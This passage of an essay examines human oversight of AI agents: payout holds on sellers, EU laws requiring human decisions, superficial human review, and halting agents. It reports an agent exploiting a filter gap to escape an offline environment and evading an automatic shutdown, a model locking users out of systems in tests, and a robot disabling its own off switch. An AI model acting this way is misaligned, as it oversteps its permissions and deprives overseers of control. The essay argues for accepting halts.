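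Suppose the system cuts off the session of an accountant who is filing a client's tax return ten minutes before the deadline. Staff restore the session half an hour later, and the return is late. Cutting off a session is in the second tier, so the agent could do it alone. Disconnecting a spare test machine is in the third tier and needs a person, although anyone can reconnect the machine and nobody will miss it in the meantime. The designers presumably put disconnection in the strictest tier because so much can depend on a machine. If so, they were already classifying disconnection by its consequences, at least for the organisation that runs the network.

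The marketplace could likewise limit the interim loss to its sellers. Suppose the agent may cost an honest seller at most 50 dollars before a person decides. It could then place a full hold, which costs the seller 200 dollars a day, for 6 hours, or a partial hold, which costs 40 dollars a day, for 30 hours. If no staff member has decided by then, the hold ends.

A limit like this still lets the agent act quickly. At 40% suspicion, leaving the seller alone for the six hours until a person is free costs buyers an expected 60 dollars. A full hold for those six hours costs the seller an expected 30 dollars, and a partial hold costs buyers and the seller an expected 16 dollars combined. So the agent should act first, and a person should take over soon after.

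The limit has to apply to the combined total of the agent's holds on the same seller. A dollar limit makes little sense for a candidate just before an election or a patient about to have an operation. In those cases, a person should normally decide before the agent acts.

### What developers tell their models

An agent's behaviour also depends on how its developer trained the underlying model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude look for ways to avoid this, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

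The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, similarly told models to consider minimally disruptive and easily reversible approaches when a task might have side effects. They also required an agent and its user to agree on when the agent would stop and wait for fresh approval.

This is good advice for an agent tidying someone's files, because the person who assigned the task is also the one who would suffer from a mistake. But an agent deciding whether to impose a hold could easily conclude that it needn't ask if it looked only at reversibility. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude to consider how severe a harm is, as well as how reversible, and to care about people outside the conversation. An agent that followed all of this advice would take the seller's ten days into account.

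Models can also impose restrictions that nobody requested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the model locking users out of systems in tests. A preference for reversible actions wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a lockout is usually easy to reverse. The agent also needs a rule that it may restrict someone only if an overseer has given it that particular power. The marketplace's agent has permission to hold payouts. That permission doesn't entitle it to change the seller's password or write to the seller's bank, even if it suspects fraud.

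### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

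The right belongs to individuals, so it can protect a sole trader but not a company. It is debatable whether a short hold has a significant enough effect. A marketplace might argue that its holds are too brief, since guidance from European data protection authorities treats a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of significance. That argument seems weak when a sole trader loses ten days' income.

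The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital labour platform, such as a courier or driver. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

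| Law | Who it protects | When a person must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Individuals, including sole traders | Afterwards on request, if the contract or consent exception applies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms | When the platform decides a complaint |
| Platform Work Directive | People working through labour platforms | Before any restriction or suspension |

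The directive's rule makes no exception for suspensions that are short or easy to lift, so an agent could not cut off a courier for even an hour, although the 50-dollar limit would allow that. The rule doesn't protect the seller, because selling goods on a marketplace isn't platform work as the directive defines it.

The rule is easy to defend when the agent suspects a courier of faking receipts, because the platform loses very little by waiting for a manager to check the receipts in the morning. It is harder to defend when a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has just attacked them, because the platform then needs someone awake who can suspend the driver within minutes. A large company can afford a night desk, so the rule is workable, but the driver may pick up another passenger before anyone at the desk has read the report.

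### Whether a signature adds any judgment

A law can require a human decision without ensuring that the human thinks about it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Under the data protection authorities' guidance, too, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result.

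The time staff have to review each hold matters a great deal. Suppose the agent flags 19,400 of the marketplace's million sellers. At 6 seconds each, staff finish in about 32 hours of work. At 15 minutes each, they need 4,850 hours, more than two people can work in a year. In both cases the marketplace can truthfully say that a person approved every hold.

Published speed figures can leave out the time a person takes to review a recommendation. Vallabhaneni and colleagues give a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that ends in human approval, but their breakdown of that time covers only software. More than half of it is spent writing an explanation for the operator, and no time is included for the operator to read it. The figure therefore measures how quickly a recommendation appears on the screen, but not whether anyone weighed it or how long that would take.

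Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They would reserve human attention for steps that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the one who gave the agent its task. A hold on a seller always meets the last condition. Of the 63 public documents they audited, only 6 made clear where in the process a person or policy could step in, and only 4 made clear whether the check on an agent's work was independent of the agent.

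Suppose the marketplace can pay for 2,500 hours of review. That is less than 8 minutes for each of the 19,400 sellers if staff divide their time evenly. The agent has weak evidence against 10,000 of them, and 9 in 10 of those are honest. If staff reviewed only this group, they could spend 15 minutes on each case, and they would find far more mistakes than among the 9,400 sellers with strong evidence against them. Under a rule like the Platform Work Directive's, though, the marketplace couldn't leave those 9,400 to the agent. It would have to find more hours or spend less time on each doubtful case.

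A marketplace can also test whether its reviewers catch bad recommendations by planting some to hold sellers it knows to be honest, much as airports show X-ray screeners images of bags with fictional weapons inside. If reviewers approve 97% of real recommendations and 95% of planted ones, they are barely distinguishing between them. Adding staff may not help, because reviewers may instead need evidence the agent didn't select, or assurance that nobody will blame them for refusing.

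Reviewers look at one case at a time, so even good ones can miss a fault that shows up only across thousands of holds. Someone has to be able to halt the agent itself to deal with such a fault.

### Stopping the agent

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a research question in a training environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The agent then kept running for about two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, and someone eventually stopped the agent by hand.

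OpenAI had published a rule for such cases a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

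OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. It has also described a central halt system in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay occurs because stored permission checks take time to expire, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

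If Control Room breaks down, model output stops too. The company accepts the risk of halting sound work by accident so that a fault in the halt system can't leave a dangerous model running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes this kind of containment central to its safeguards during research.

Other designs also let people stop the agent at any time. Administrators of SENTINEL-RL can reduce the whole system to rule-based logging in under a minute. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

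The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue. The same rule would be harsh on sellers, because the marketplace could hold anyone who failed to prove their innocence in half an hour. It is easier to justify for an agent because OpenAI bears most of the loss when it pauses its own research, and it can shorten the delay by fixing the problem. An honest seller bears the loss from a hold that protects other people, and can only wait for the review to finish.

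This difference also helps to justify a pause without an end date. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports OpenAI's statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A hold on a seller needs a deadline because the marketplace may have little reason to hurry, whereas a company that has stopped its own most valuable work has a strong reason to hurry, and the danger is that it will restart too soon. By late October, OpenAI had announced that training was under way again, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

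### What a halt costs

Halting an agent is itself a provisional action, and it causes losses until the halt is lifted. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Safety research needed the same computers, and OpenAI was moving that work to the new environments first so that the research could restart sooner. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run, giving up at least part of what it had spent on the old one.

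When an agent handles other people's money, the timing of a halt also matters. Suppose the marketplace's agent is refunding buyers from a fraudulent seller's balance. It takes 3,000 dollars out of the balance and then pays the buyers. If staff halt it between the two steps, the money has left the seller's balance but hasn't reached the buyers. Stopping the model's output can prevent the next instruction, but it can't recall one the agent has already sent to a bank.

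The marketplace can make the two steps a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. If that is impossible, it can use compensating transactions to undo the first step when the second doesn't happen. A halted agent can't run these, so the marketplace needs a separate program or a staff member to do it.

A halt can also leave the agent's earlier holds in place. Suppose 9,900 honest sellers are under full holds when the marketplace stops its agent, and only the agent can lift them. Each day of the halt costs those sellers $1.98 million, and the marketplace might have stopped the agent because it was placing too many holds. Staff should therefore be able to lift holds without the agent, and each hold should still expire at its own time limit while the agent is off.

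### Who should weigh the cost

These losses give overseers reason to think before they halt an agent, choose a good moment if there is time, and stop only the faulty part if they can. It doesn't follow that the agent should resist a halt when it thinks the losses are too high.

Suppose staff notice that the agent is placing far more holds than usual and order it to stop. It is in the middle of a refund, and sorting out the unfinished transfer will cost 500 dollars. If the agent is working properly, the halt wastes that money. If it is faulty, another hour would put 25 honest sellers under ten-day holds, at a total cost of 50,000 dollars. Staff should halt the agent if

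p × 50,000 > (1 − p) × 500

where *p* is the chance that the agent is faulty. This is true when *p* is above about 1%.

The agent could do the same calculation, and if it is working properly it might do it better than the staff, because it knows more about the refund. But an agent with a subtle fault may have no sign of it, so it may put *p*, the chance of a fault, at 0.1%, just as a sound agent would. Both would then conclude that the halt costs more than it saves, and carry on. If 95 of every 100 agents that staff try to halt are sound and 5 are faulty, resistance by the sound agents saves 47,500 dollars in unfinished transfers, while resistance by the faulty ones costs 250,000 dollars in wrongful holds.

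Staff make mistakes too, but a fault in the agent doesn't distort their judgement. A halt is useful mainly as a check that doesn't depend on the agent, which it can't be if the agent has to agree to it.

An agent can resist being halted if its formula makes it account for what would be lost in its absence. Heitzig and Potham's robot, for example, usually disables the button that would destroy it. In doing so, it takes the choice away from the people it is trying to benefit.

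The agent can tell staff what harm stopping would do, for example that a transfer is half finished and would take four seconds to complete, and they can decide whether to let it finish. If they don't answer, it stops. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may disagree with a decision and say so, but it may not express the disagreement by resisting shutdown. The constitution accepts that this could sometimes lead to a worse outcome, and its reason is that people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough.

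In some cases this seems plainly wrong. Suppose an agent is switching a hospital ward from mains power to a generator. It has disconnected the mains and needs three more seconds to connect the generator when someone at the company that runs the agent, alarmed by an unrelated fault, halts every agent at once. The ward loses power and a patient on a ventilator dies. The agent knew this would happen, but the person who ordered the halt did not, and would have wanted the agent to carry on if they had. On this view, an agent that cares about people ought to take the three seconds.

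People should settle this case before it arises. The hospital's engineers can define the switch between power supplies as a single step, so that a halt takes effect only when the switch is complete. They can set a limit of, say, five seconds and have a separate device enforce it. The agent then has its overseers' permission to finish the switch, so it isn't resisting anyone by doing so. If the agent tries to use the five seconds for something else, or asks for five more, the device cuts it off.

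Even with planning, an agent will sometimes stop when it would have been better to continue. But if agents were allowed to continue in order to prevent serious harm, a faulty agent could use that exception too. An agent that wrongly believed it was protecting a ward would have the same reason to continue as one that was right. The people ordering the halt would have no quick way to tell the two apart, and the fault might be extremely dangerous.

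This reply assumes that the overseer is acting in good faith. A thief with access to the marketplace's halt system could stop the fraud agent for an hour and empty several accounts. The marketplace can reduce that risk by limiting access, logging every halt and alerting a second person when one begins. Letting the agent judge whether a halt order is honest would add little protection, since a faulty agent might judge every halt to be an attack. An agent that always stops when told to can still refuse an order to send the thief money, so accepting halts gives the thief less power than general obedience would.

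The seller is in a similar position under a hold. An honest seller who knows that the marketplace has made a mistake may appeal, complain or go to court, but may not break into the payment system to release the money. The seller has a claim that the agent lacks when it reports a mistake, because the loss is the seller's own and the marketplace owes the seller an answer. When the agent stops, most of the loss falls on sellers, buyers and the marketplace, and the overseer can hear from them directly.

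The argument also depends on how well people can check an agent. If engineers could show that an agent reliably recognised when a transfer was unsafe to interrupt, its overseers would have good reason to let it finish such transfers before stopping. They could withdraw that permission if the evidence changed, which they couldn't do if the agent had granted it to itself.
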